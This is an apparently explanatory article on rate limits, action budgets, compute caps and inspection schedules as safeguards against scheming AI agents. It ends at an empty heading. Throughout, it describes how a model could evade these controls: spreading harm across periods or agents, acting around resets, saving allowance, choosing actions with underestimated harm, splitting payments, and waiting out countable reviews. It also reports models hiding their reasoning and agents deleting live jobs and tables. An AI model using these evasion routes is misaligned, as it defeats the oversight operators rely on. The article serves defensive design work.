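# Rate limits, action budgets and compute caps as safeguards against scheming AI models

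## What the limits are, and why the model is assumed to know them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, call web services, edit files and choose its next step without waiting for a person. Operators, the companies and engineers who run such agents, usually limit how many actions an agent may take in an hour, how many it may take in total, or how much computation it may use. Most of these limits exist because agents can quickly make damaging mistakes. AI safety researchers also worry about scheming models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and hide this from them. A limit that stops mistakes may be much less effective against a scheming model, because the model can learn what the limit is and plan around it. How much protection remains depends on what the limit counts, who does the counting, and whether anyone monitors the agent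 as it uses up its allowance.

### Three kinds of limit

A rate limit is a ceiling on actions, data or money per unit of time. A familiar example is the daily withdrawal limit on a bank card, which means a thief with the card and its code can empty the account only over more than one day. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, calls a rate limit "a ceiling that refills".

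Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for the service through which other programs use its Claude models, describes two ways that limits refill. The limits on requests and tokens per minute (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) refill continuously up to a maximum. The limit on spending, which is $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month on the standard tiers, resets on the first day of the next month. Anthropic uses the name "rate limit" only for the per-minute ceilings, but money per month is also a rate, with a longer period. The service may also enforce a limit over a shorter period than the stated one, treating 60 requests per minute as one per second, which rules out a burst of 60 in the first second.

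An action budget limits the total number or total cost of actions in a task, session or period. Once it is used up, waiting does not restore it within that task, session or period. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent met a source doctored to keep supplying new subtopics. Without a budget, the agent made 500 tool calls, the point at which the demonstration stopped, at a simulated cost of $10. With a budget, it made one call for $0.02. The comparison somewhat overstates the budget's effect, because the protected agent also had an automatic cut-off and a limit on how deep its searches could nest.

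A compute cap is a limit on the computation a model may use, counted in tokens, processor time, operations or money. Like a chess clock, it limits thinking without restricting the choice of moves. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a cap on Anthropic's platform for hosted agents. The platform adds up the token cost of everything in a session, including any subagents, and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. In the worked example, a session with a $0.10 cap stopped at $0.12. The platform checks the total between requests and lets the request that crosses the cap finish, so a session can exceed its cap by up to the cost of one request.

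### Where the limit sits

An operator can place a limit in the model's instructions, in the software around the model, or in the network and hardware underneath.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a limit of the first sort. The model sees a running countdown of the tokens it has left for a task and paces itself to fit. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and notes that Claude may exceed the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would do more damage than finishing it. A separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens, whatever the model does. Limits in the surrounding software work the same way. A proxy, a program through which all the agent's outgoing calls must pass, counts the calls and blocks any over the limit. At lower levels, the network can restrict how much data leaves a building, as Anthropic does for the systems that hold its model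 weights, and a job cannot use more processors than its machine has.

Only limits enforced outside the model can constrain a model that will not cooperate, because an instruction works only if the model decides to follow it. Malhotra reports that one sentence of guidance in an agent's context file works about 80 percent of the time. That rate is useful for an agent that is trying to help and occasionally forgets, but it doesn't predict the behavior of an agent that complies when it loses little by doing so and stops when it has something to gain. With a countdown, such an agent knows exactly how much of its allowance remains, but it is still free to exceed it. The proxy enforces the limit by comparing two numbers, and nothing the model argues can affect the comparison.

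The counter and the agent's identity must also be outside the agent's control. Malhotra points out that if the agent states its own identity with each request, it can get a fresh allowance by changing its name. He recommends that the proxy attach an identity that the agent cannot edit and that any job the agent starts inherits. Exceptions to the limits must be outside the agent's control too. After an accident described below, a neighbouring team at Anthropic capped deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each area of the system, and built an emergency override that does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person.

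### Accidents and scheming

The accident involved a cleanup agent meant to delete running computing jobs that it classed as no longer useful. One stage of its filter evaluated to nothing, so the filter matched every job, and the agent deleted about 200 of them, the work of roughly 20 engineers, in 90 seconds. Malhotra thinks a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial-services company hit a corrupted value, tried to repair it in a loop, and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Nobody had attacked either agent. Much of the everyday use of limits is even more routine. For example, the expense-management company Ramp bars the most advanced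 models from certain tasks that loop overnight, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, which quotes an economist there.

Suppose the accounting agent had been limited to 100 calls an hour. At the same price per call, its first hour would have cost about $330, and it would have spent most of that hour running into refusals, which engineers tend to notice. Now suppose the 15,000 calls are steps in a plan. A model that knows the limit makes 100 calls an hour, never triggers a refusal, and finishes in 150 hours, a little over six days. Because this model plans around the limit, while an agent stuck in a loop keeps calling regardless, the limit no longer alerts engineers to the problem.

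Definitions of scheming differ in ways that bear on this contrast. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", and compares the scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. To an outsider, he looks as lawful as an honest trader and better at the job. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) requires both misalignment (the system's goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend) and covertness (it conceals its activities, aims or abilities). Under this definition, an agent that openly works around a limit to finish its task falls between accident and scheming, because it is misaligned but not covert. It responds to limits, but it leaves traces that a scheming model would try to avoid.

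*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, gives its annotators a narrower definition of scheming. The agent must pursue a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power, and must deliberately hide that goal, for instance by presenting a grab for resources as an efficiency measure. Which of these goals the agent has matters little for limits, since a cap on transfers has the same problem whatever the money is for. The requirement that the goal be long-term matters a good deal, because a model whose goals end with the session has no use for the next day's allowance and little reason to be patient.

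Researchers disagree about whether any deployed model fits these definitions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of the research, treats the claim that AI systems can scheme as several separate claims: that they may have goals that diverge from people's, that they may tend to pursue those goals autonomously, and that they are capable of doing so. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation that worked with OpenAI, thought the models it had tested were incapable of the most concerning forms of scheming and found that their covert behaviour was mostly reactive.

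Those judgements concern models that have since been replaced. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026 and counted 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, none of them catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The count depends on what users chose to post. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* offers weaker, second-hand evidence. It relays a report by the news site Axios that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. An operator can examine a limit without settling whether any particular model is scheming.

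### The known-rules assumption

Deciding how much to assume such a model knows is similar to a problem cryptographers faced long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second held that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In the modern reading, everything about the system may be public except the key, a short secret that its users can easily replace. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". The principle relies on the secrecy of the key alone because the design of a widely used system leaks, through captured equipment, bribed staff or patient study of the software, and a leaked design is slow and expensive to replace.

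The known-rules assumption applies this to limits by assuming that the model knows which limits apply, how large they are and when they reset. Nobody has to show that a given model knows this, because a limit that holds against everything an informed model could do also holds against an uninformed one, which has no extra actions available. An operator can still keep a secret that works like a cryptographic key, such as a random draw that decides which actions a person will inspect.

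Models can learn their limits in ordinary ways. Sometimes the operator tells them, as with the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets. Sometimes they learn from error messages. When a customer of Anthropic's service exceeds the monthly spending cap, the error message gives the date and hour at which access returns, and when a customer exceeds a per-minute limit, the message identifies which one. Successful responses also include fields that list the current limit, the amount remaining and the time when the full amount will be available again. These fields go to the program that made the request, so the model sees them only if that program passes them on or if the model wrote the program. Anthropic also publishes its standard limits for each model on a public web page that an agent with web search could read.

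An operator might respond by hiding the limits, but cooperative agents need to know them too. An agent that knows its budget can summarise its findings before the tokens run out instead of stopping in the middle of a step, and honest software needs the reset time to schedule retries. The limits would also not stay secret for long, since any agent that reaches one learns roughly where it is. Uncertainty might make a scheming model leave itself a margin, but the operator cannot tell how wide that margin is and so cannot rely on it.

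Direct evidence of what models know about their limits has to come from experiments on whether they track their budgets. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, made a related remark about monitoring in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. He said that models in training "are aware that they're being monitored" and that evading the monitors is their most efficient route to reward. This is a researcher's impression and concerns monitors rather than limits, but an agent that takes account of one safeguard could plausibly take account of another.

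### Spreading, timing and saving

A model that knows the rules can work within them in three basic ways. One is spreading, which means dividing a harmful project among actions, periods or agents so that each part stays within its limit. For example, the model could spread the 15,000 calls over six days, or 150 agents could make 100 calls each and finish in an hour.

Timing means choosing when to act based on what the model knows about limits and checks. For instance, if a daily allowance resets at midnight, a model can use two days' allowance in a few minutes by acting just before and just after midnight.

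Saving means keeping allowance, or the products of earlier work, for later use. How much allowance a model can save depends on carry-over, the part of an unused allowance that remains available in a later period. But the model can save finished plans, code and notes under almost any limit.

The first of these patterns can arise without any intent. SC Media quotes OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, on long conversations where the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. No single request exceeds its limit, but the total across many sessions still reaches hundreds of dollars. Saving finished work needs no special design either. When Avilla's session hit its cap, its files and conversation stayed intact, which is what a customer wants from a pause.

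### What a limit is for

Operators may want a limit to do any of three things. One is to cap total harm, which requires a finite total allowance and a bound on the effect of each unit of it. A budget of 50 deletions caps the loss at 50 workloads if it counts workloads, but if it counts commands, a single command with a faulty filter can delete everything. A rate limit alone doesn't cap the total, since 50 deletions an hour allows 1,200 a day for as long as the run lasts. Some actions also do all their damage at once. For these, Malhotra proposes an "undo test", under which a second person must approve the action if the agent can't restore the previous state by itself or if an error would do too much damage.

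Another aim is to give people time to notice a problem and respond. A rate limit is the natural tool for this, but someone still has to notice the problem. Malhotra's team tracked how many investigations one of its agents opened per hour. One morning the number rose well above its usual level, and the system paged the engineer on duty. Dozens of failed jobs had a common cause, but the agent was treating each as a separate problem. The engineer would have seen nothing odd in any single investigation. The alarm worked because the agent was not trying to keep the number down. A model that knows the usual level can stay below it, so the extra time helps only if some check can catch activity below that level.

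The last aim is to make harm harder to carry out. Under a tight limit, a harmful project takes more steps and more time, uses up allowance the model needs for its visible work, and gives inspectors more chances to catch it. How much this hinders the model depends on its circumstances. A six-day delay defeats the plan if the operator is going to replace the model in five days, but matters little if the model expects to run for a year and nobody inspects its work.

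## The mathematics of how much harm a limit can bound

To cap total harm, an operator needs to know how many actions an agent can take and how much harm each one can do. Decades ago, network engineers worked out how to bound data traffic, and their result applies unchanged to the number of actions an agent takes. The harm per action is harder to bound, because a model that knows the rules can choose the most harmful actions they permit.

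### The token-bucket bound

Engineers call a limit that refills continuously up to a maximum a token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, specifies one by its fill rate and its capacity. Permits drip into the bucket at a rate r, and the bucket holds at most b of them. Each action takes out one permit, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. (The textbook calls the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the word fragments that language models read.)

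An agent can take at most b + rT actions in a period of length T, because each action uses one permit, the bucket holds at most b permits at the start, and at most rT more arrive during the period. If no permitted action can do more than h of harm, the total harm in the period is at most h × (b + rT).

The count is a basic result of network calculus, the mathematics of worst-case traffic and delay. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (2026) traces it to work by Cruz. *Trade-off between accuracy and tractability of network calculus in FIFO networks* (2020) gives the same formula for data, where at most b + r(t − s) can arrive between times s and t. This bound holds for every period, so a model cannot exceed it by choosing when to start.

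Suppose the bucket holds 60 permits and refills at 20 an hour. In a week (168 hours), the agent can take at most 60 + 20 × 168 = 3,420 actions. If someone stops it two hours after its first harmful action, it can take at most 60 + 20 × 2 = 100 actions in those two hours. If each action can cause at most $50 in losses, the total loss is at most $171,000 over the week and $5,000 over the two hours.

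An agent can reach this ceiling. Juniper Networks, a network-equipment maker, documents a limiter whose bucket starts full, which allows an immediate burst of the full capacity. *On Packet Reordering in Time-Sensitive Networks* (2020) notes that a sender can always match the b + rT curve exactly. In the example, the agent would take 60 actions at once and then one every three minutes. Ordinary work rarely follows that pattern for long, but a model that has both the burst size and the refill rate can follow it indefinitely.

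A rate limit therefore turns the delay before a response into a bound on harm. If D is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the agent can no longer act, the harm is at most h × (b + rD). An operator who can tolerate 100 harmful actions has to cut the refill rate from 20 an hour to 4 if responding takes ten hours instead of two. Most of D may be the time it takes someone to notice. Unless checks come at random, a scheming model will try to lengthen that time, for example by acting outside the hours when people check.

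If nobody responds, the rate limit only postpones the harm. The ceiling of 3,420 actions after a week rises to 14,460 after thirty days and keeps rising. An action budget adds a fixed ceiling. With a budget of 500 actions on top of the same rate limit, the agent can use up the budget in 22 hours, and then it has to stop.

That ceiling holds only if nothing restores the budget. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies systems in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier step and renew its allowance of attempts. If each step has its own limit on such repairs, two steps can go on repairing each other forever without either reaching its limit. If a single limit of R repairs covers the whole system, the total number of attempts is at most (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' allowances. With a limit of four repairs, ten steps with three attempts each can make up to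 150 attempts, compared with 30 if the system allows no repairs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also require the software to enforce a spending ceiling during an attempt. A check between attempts lets the last one exceed the ceiling, as happened in Avilla's session with the $0.10 cap. When the team audited its own work, it found six bounds that were declared in a readable place but that nothing enforced. The formula b + rT applies only to a limiter that works, so an operator has to test the limiter before relying on the formula.

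### Carry-over and the largest burst

A token bucket saves unused permits up to its capacity b. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026) describes b as the largest amount of data that can arrive simultaneously. For an agent, b is the largest number of actions it can take before anyone has had time to react.

An empty bucket that holds up to 60 permits and refills at 20 an hour is full after three hours, so a model that stays idle for a week has no more permits than one that stays idle for an afternoon. If unused permits never expired, a model that started with 60 would have 3,420 after an idle week. It could use them all, plus the 40 that arrive during the two hours before someone stops it. The bound would rise from 100 actions to 3,460, even with the same long-run rate and speed of response.

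A faster response can't remove the burst. Halving the response time from two hours to one lowers the bound only from 100 actions to 80, and even an instant response leaves 60. Whenever the response takes less than b/r, three hours in this case, more than half of the bound comes from the burst, and the operator may gain more by shrinking the bucket. A bucket that holds one permit lowers the two-hour bound to 41, but it also slows ordinary work, which tends to come in bursts too. An agent that begins a task by opening 40 files would need almost two hours to open them.

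If a limit resets at a fixed time, a model can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it, even though unused allowance does not carry over. For the same average rate, a longer period allows a larger burst. A limit of 20 actions an hour allows 40 in quick succession, while a limit of 480 a day allows 960.

### Harm that needs many actions and harm that needs one

Suppose a harmful project needs n actions. If n is no more than b, the model can finish immediately. Otherwise it needs at least (n − b)/r hours. If the limit is the same as before and an operator stops the model after two hours, whether it finishes depends almost entirely on n.

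| Actions the project needs | Earliest completion | Share done when the agent is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at once | all |
| 60 | at once | all |
| 100 | 2 hours | all |
| 1,000 | 47 hours | 10% |
| 15,000 | 31 days | 0.7% |

Limits work well against the projects at the bottom of the table. If the model is copying customer records one at a time, stopping it at 10% prevents about 90% of the harm. Some projects do no harm until they are complete, so stopping them any earlier prevents all of it. For example, a large encrypted file may be useless to a thief who has only part of it. If the network limits outgoing data to one gigabyte an hour, copying a one-terabyte file takes about 1,000 hours, so the operator has about six weeks to notice.

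A limit above zero does almost nothing to prevent harm that takes only one action. If a single email can do the damage, lowering the limit from 20 emails an hour to 2 makes the agent much less useful without reducing the risk. The operator has to withhold the action or require approval for it, as Malhotra's undo test does.

If the limit counts deleted jobs instead of commands, a mass deletion moves down the table. A command that deletes 200 jobs then needs 200 permits and fails, because the bucket never holds more than 60.

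Multiplying by h also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm each action would do alone. A model could leak a password one character at a time in twenty messages, each harmless alone, and the last message would do nearly all the damage. The bound still holds if h is the most harm that one more action could add, given everything the agent has already done. That is harder to work out than a separate rating for each kind of action, but an operator who rates the messages separately will set h far too low.

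### When the model chooses which actions to spend

Operators are more likely to know the average harm of an action than the maximum. Suppose a company's log contains 10,000 permitted actions, of which ten cost $500 each and the rest cost nothing. The average is $0.50 per action, so 100 actions should cost about $50 if the agent makes honest mistakes at the usual rate. A scheming model can choose a $500 action all 100 times and cost the company $50,000.

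The average harm per action in the log can't bound total harm, because it depends on the mix of actions and the model controls that mix. The bound h × (b + rT) holds for any mix because it multiplies the harm of the worst single action, h, by the most actions the limit allows in time T. An operator who knows which actions are available can sometimes tighten the bound by adding up the harm from the worst ones. If only eight $500 actions exist and everything else is harmless, the model can do at most $4,000 of harm, however many permits it has.

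Here the worst case overstates the harm from accidents by a factor of 1,000. An operator who trusts the agent would waste most of its usefulness by planning for a $50,000 loss. For an operator who doesn't trust it, the least disruptive improvement may be to lower h. Capping each payment at $50 cuts the bound tenfold without reducing the number of actions.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues encounter the same problem in engineering in *CASEL* (preprint, October 2026), which proposes a controller that decides how much checking each of an agent's actions deserves. The controller multiplies the estimated probability that an action is wrong by the estimated harm if it is. Actions that score below a threshold can run directly. The operator sets the threshold from past records so that, with 90% confidence in their test, the average harm of the directly executed actions stays under a chosen level.

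In their simulation, the true average never exceeded that level. But the guarantee assumes that new actions come from the same distribution as the records, and it covers the approved actions only as a group. Zhang and colleagues warn that a smaller selection from the group can concentrate the harmful actions. A scheming model that can tell which actions score below the threshold would make such a selection.

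### A ledger of expected harm

The same preprint describes a budget measured in harm instead of number of actions. The controller estimates the harm of each action before running it directly and keeps a running total of these estimates. If the next estimate would take the total over the budget, the action goes to some form of checking instead. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected total harm of the directly executed actions is at most the budget, provided each estimate is at least the action's true expected harm given everything known when the controller decides.

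The proof bounds the expected harm at each step and then adds up the steps. By the condition, whatever has happened before a step, its expected harm is at most the amount deducted from the budget for it. This is true for every possible history, so it is also true on average over all of them. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the steps influence one another, so the expected total harm is at most the expected total deduction. The controller never lets the total deduction exceed the budget, so the expected total harm can't exceed it either.

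Suppose an action would do 0.4 of harm if it went wrong, on a scale where 1 is the most a single action can do. If the agent gets such actions wrong 5% of the time, each has an expected harm of 0.02. A budget of 0.08 allows four of them, with an expected total harm of 0.08, consistent with the theorem.

The proof is valid, but a scheming model violates its assumption about how much each action deducts from the budget. The 5% is the error rate of an agent that is trying to get the action right. When the model picks the action because it does harm, the probability of harm is close to 100%, and the true expected harm is about 0.4. The controller still deducts only 0.02 per action, so four actions can do about 1.6 of harm, twenty times the budget, with nothing unusual in the ledger.

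An operator might include the chance that the model is scheming in the estimate of an action's harm. At a chance of 1%, the expected harm of the action rises to 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.024, and the budget allows three such actions. If the 1% is right, this brings expected harm back within the budget, but only as an average over many deployments. In the one deployment in a hundred where the model is scheming, the three actions do 1.2 of harm, fifteen times the budget.

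The condition fails even without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues tested the ledger in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 120,000 actions each, deducting the controller's best estimate of each action's expected harm from the budget. That estimate was too low on 54% of the steps that ran directly, since a best estimate errs in either direction about equally often. Actual harm from those steps exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10% and a budget of 0.08 by 2%. The excess was so small because underestimates and overestimates largely cancelled out. A model that can recognise which actions have underestimated harm would choose those, leaving no overestimates to offset them.

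The ledger also made the controller worse at its ordinary job. With equal compute, the share of runs with a severely harmful action rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because once the ledger was full, the controller used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. With the ledger, the controller also sent fewer actions to human approval (4.3% compared with 8.7%), so some of the difference reflects less human attention. Zhang and colleagues leave the ledger out of their default design. They assumed rather than measured the effectiveness of each kind of check, so these percentages are useful for ranking designs within the simulation but don't predict harm in a real deployment.

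The ledger can bound the harm from a scheming model if the operator assumes that every action will go wrong and deducts its full consequence, 0.4 in the example, from the budget. The operator then needs an upper limit on the consequence but no estimate of the model's reliability. A budget of 0.08 is then too small for even one such action. Allowing four requires a budget of 1.6, and the operator has to be willing to lose that much.

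### Reserves for individual actions

The preprint *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, May 2026) is more cautious in setting how much of the budget each action uses. Software between the model and its tools compares each action with a safe default, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. It then sets a reserve, which is a high estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than the default. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and runs the action. Otherwise, it uses the default or asks a person. It doesn't restore the deducted amount if the action turns out to be harmless.

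Each reserve has to cover the loss with high probability, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose a run has 100 actions and each reserve has at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. The chance that at least one reserve is too small is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the total loss stays within the total of the reserves throughout the run, and the budget caps that total. This guarantee is stronger than that of Zhang and colleagues' ledger, because it covers the losses in a single run instead of an average over many. It also requires larger reserves, which grow with the length of the run because each action must have a smaller chance of error.

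Chen's database test shows that when one action can do most of the harm, a slightly larger budget can allow a much larger loss. He replayed 360 recorded runs, in which three models had proposed changes to a database, under budgets of different sizes. Deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a table, and the mean loss was $227. Raising the budget by 4%, to 6,500, let 53% of the runs delete a table and roughly quadrupled the mean loss to $947, not far below the average of about $1,075 without any limit.

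In a small live test with a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. With a budget of 500, none of the three models could delete it, but once the budget was large enough to allow the worst action, the outcome depended on the model.

Reserves also fail if the software assesses each action separately. In one of Chen's stress tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so the software blocked it under a budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons needed no reserve because each was within the cap for small payments, and the full $500 went out. His remedy is to base the reserve on the running total, with 1.5 units for every dollar above the first $50. The ten coupons would then need 675 units in total, the same as the single refund.

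*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, when the charge depends only on the running total, the charges for the parts add up to the charge for the whole, so splitting doesn't reduce the total charge. Even so, seven of the ten coupons, worth $350 in total, would be issued before the budget of 500 ran out. Chen therefore has the software calculate the charge for the whole set before issuing any coupons. That works when the software can see the set in advance, but a scheming model has no reason to reveal that its first coupon is one of ten.

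The statistical guarantee has the same weakness as the ledger. Reserves set from past actions are reliable for new actions that resemble the old ones. In the foundations paper, Chen notes that the standard method generally loses its validity when the agent's choices depend on the reserves themselves, as the known-rules assumption implies they do. He suggests that adaptive methods might fix this but does not prove that they work against an adversary, and *Insuring Every Action* leaves agents that plan around the published terms to future work. An error rate of 0.05% means that about one action in 2,000 has too small a reserve, and a scheming model can look for these actions, which an ordinary agent seldom takes.

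Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers strategic behaviour by operators who want to pay less for insurance, rather than by the AI agents themselves. The contract prevents some tricks that a scheming model could also use, for instance by charging one account for everything an owner's agents do. Chen cautions that a contract operators can't manipulate may still permit safety failures.

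Against a scheming model, the reserve for each action has to equal the largest loss that action could cause, whatever the model intends. The total loss then can't exceed the budget, so the guarantee needs no statistics. But honest work then requires a large budget. A customer-service agent that issues 100 refunds a day, each of up to $500, would need a daily budget of $50,000, even if its mistakes normally cost a few hundred dollars.

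## Game theory of timing and saving when checks are limited

Operators who set a budget that allows more loss than they can accept rely on people to catch misuse, and people can review only part of what an agent does. Suppose a security team can read an agent's full log on two of the next ten days. A scheming model can avoid review by acting on one of the other eight, so the team tries to pick days the model can't predict.

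During the Cold War, mathematicians calculated how much protection a few inspections give against an opponent who can count them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted at the time to verify arms-control agreements with few inspections.

### The inspection game

In 1962 Melvin Dresher analysed a game between an inspector, who has m checks to use over n periods, and a party that may violate a treaty in one of those periods. The inspected party sees each check, so it always knows how many remain. The inspector discovers a violation only by checking in the period when it occurs, and a discovery ends the game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the analysis to a party that plans k violations, each with its own reward.

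If a violation goes undetected, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the violator loses F, the penalty factor, and in the simplest version the inspector gains F. When F = 1, the violator loses as much if caught as it gains if undetected.

In each period, the two sides choose at the same time. This table gives the security team's payoffs on the first of the ten days, for one planned violation and F = 1.

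| | The model complies | The model violates |
|---|---|---|
| The team reviews the log | −0.80 (nine days and one review remain) | +1 (the team catches it and the game ends) |
| The team does not review | −0.61 (nine days and two reviews remain) | −1 (the violation succeeds) |

If the team were certain to review the first day, the model would comply and then face only one review over the remaining nine days. It would violate on the first day if the team were certain not to review. Each side therefore does best by choosing at random. The team's best probability of reviewing is the one that makes violating and complying equally attractive to the model, which here is 10/56, or about 18%. A violation then gives the team a payoff of −1 with probability 46/56 and +1 with probability 10/56, which averages −36/56, or about −0.64. Compliance on the first day leads to the same average. The model's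 best strategy is to violate that day with a probability of about 9%.

Von Stengel proves a formula for any number of periods, checks and planned violations. Let C(n, m) be the number of ways to choose m periods out of n, and let S(n, m) = F^m + C(n, 1) × F^(m−1) + … + C(n, m). If every violation is worth 1, the value of the game to the inspector is

−[C(n−1, m) + C(n−2, m) + … + C(n−k, m)] / S(n, m),

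and the best probability of a check in the first period is S(n−1, m−1)/S(n, m). After each period, the inspector recalculates with the periods and checks that remain. In the example, S(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and C(9, 2) = 36. With five reviews instead of two, the value is −126/638, or about −0.20, and the team reviews the first day with a probability of 40%.

### Projects that take several days

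If a model plans three violations, the value for ten days and two reviews is −(36 + 28 + 21)/56 = −85/56, or about −1.52. This loss is less than 1.93, which is three times the loss from one violation, because catching one violation prevents the later ones. Even against a model that would violate on eight of the ten days, the team loses only 2.14 on average.

If the penalty is proportional to what the violator stood to gain at that point, the best schedule is the same for every k, so the team doesn't need to know how many violations it has already missed. Von Stengel proves that this condition is necessary. Shutting down a model is the same penalty whether it was stealing one record or a million, so an operator can't rely on the best schedule being the same for every k.

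The formula also covers violations of unequal value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes a bomb. Suppose a harmful project is worth 1 to the model, but only after three days of work that the team doesn't catch. The expected loss falls from 36/56 to 21/56, or about 0.38, and to 1/56 if the project needs eight such days.

A rate limit can make reviews more effective. If a limit of 50 actions a day stretches a 150-action project from one day to three, two reviews prevent more harm than they would without the limit. This assumes that a reviewer would recognise the project as harmful from one day's actions alone.

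### An inspector bound to a schedule

The analysis so far has counted catching a violation as a gain for the inspector, but for an arms inspector it is a bad outcome because it means the treaty has failed. The game theorist Michael Maschler allowed for this in 1966 and asked what changes if the inspector announces a random schedule and commits to it, for example by using a roulette wheel to decide when to check.

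The inspector should commit to the same probabilities as before, and the other party will then comply as long as any checks remain. Von Stengel proves this for any number of planned violations. At those probabilities, the other party gains nothing by violating, and raising them very slightly would make violating strictly worse than complying. Without this commitment, an inspector who expects compliance would rather save the check, and a party that foresees this will violate.

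Suppose F = 1 and catching a violation halves the inspector's loss from it. With ten days and two reviews, the expected loss is 0.89 without commitment and 0.64 with it. An operator could commit by letting a random number generator choose the days and not letting staff skip a review when they are busy.

But compliance lasts only until the last check. With F = 1, the team uses up both reviews before the tenth day with probability 36/56, or 64%, and the model can then violate without risk. In the other 36% of cases, the team ends up with a review for every remaining day, and the model complies to the end. The team therefore never catches a model that waits for the reviews to run out. An arms inspector might accept a long period of compliance as a success, but for an operator it also means that a scheming model remains undiscovered.

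### Checks that the model cannot count

The patient model's advantage comes from knowing when the reviews have run out. An operator can remove this advantage by deciding at random each day whether to review, with the same probability whatever has happened before. Von Stengel suggests a similar extension, in which a treaty sets an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

If F = 4, the model loses four times as much when it is detected as it gains when it succeeds. With two reviews that it can count, its expected gain over the ten days is 36/101, or about 0.36. If the team instead reviews each day with a probability of 20%, which also averages two reviews, a model that violates gains 1 with a probability of 80% and loses 4 with a probability of 20%, so its expected gain is zero. Any review probability above 20% makes compliance the better choice every day, including the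 last. In general, random checks deter a violation if their probability exceeds 1/(1 + F).

If F = 1, the probability has to exceed 50%. Random draws can't make up for having too few reviews. Reviewing 20% of days at random would still leave an expected loss of 0.60, only slightly less than the 0.64 from two reviews that the model can count.

They also require spare capacity. At 20% a day, about a third of ten-day stretches will call for more than two reviews. If the team stops at two because nobody has time for a third, and the model can tell, it knows the remaining days won't be reviewed. The team could instead do a fixed number of reviews and hide which days it has reviewed. That works only if the model never sees signs of a past review, such as a question from a reviewer or a change in its permissions.

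### Checks that miss the violation

All these figures assume that a check always finds a violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) considers checks that find one only with probability λ. In a single period, the inspector must then check with probability 1/(λ(1 + F)) to make violating no better than complying. With F = 1, the inspector must check 62.5% of the time if λ is 80%, and every time if λ is 50%. If λ is lower still, even constant checking doesn't deter the violator. With a larger penalty of F = 9, deterrence is possible whenever λ is above 10%.

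A scheming model can lower λ by choosing violations that are hard to recognise. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which the violator picks the method most likely to escape detection, and the inspector, limited to an acceptable rate of false alarms, picks the test with the lowest chance of a miss in that worst case. An operator who measures λ on an agent's honest mistakes will therefore overestimate how well reviews catch a scheming model's violations.

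Spreading can lower λ too. Suppose a team reviews each day's log with a probability of 50%. A reviewer would recognise a one-day theft 90% of the time, but would recognise any single day's part of a three-day theft only 20% of the time. The chance of discovery is 45% for the one-day theft and 27% for the three-day theft, even though the team has three chances to catch the longer one. Reading all the logs since the project began, instead of just the latest day's, would remove much of this advantage, although the review might come after the theft.

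An operator with several agents also has to decide how to divide the reviewers' time. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) assumes that each additional unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise earlier work on two inspected parties, according to which the inspector should spread the effort under that condition. If each additional unit adds more than the one before, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. The second case may fit agent logs when a reviewer can detect a harmful plan only by reading the whole record.

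### Detection that comes too late

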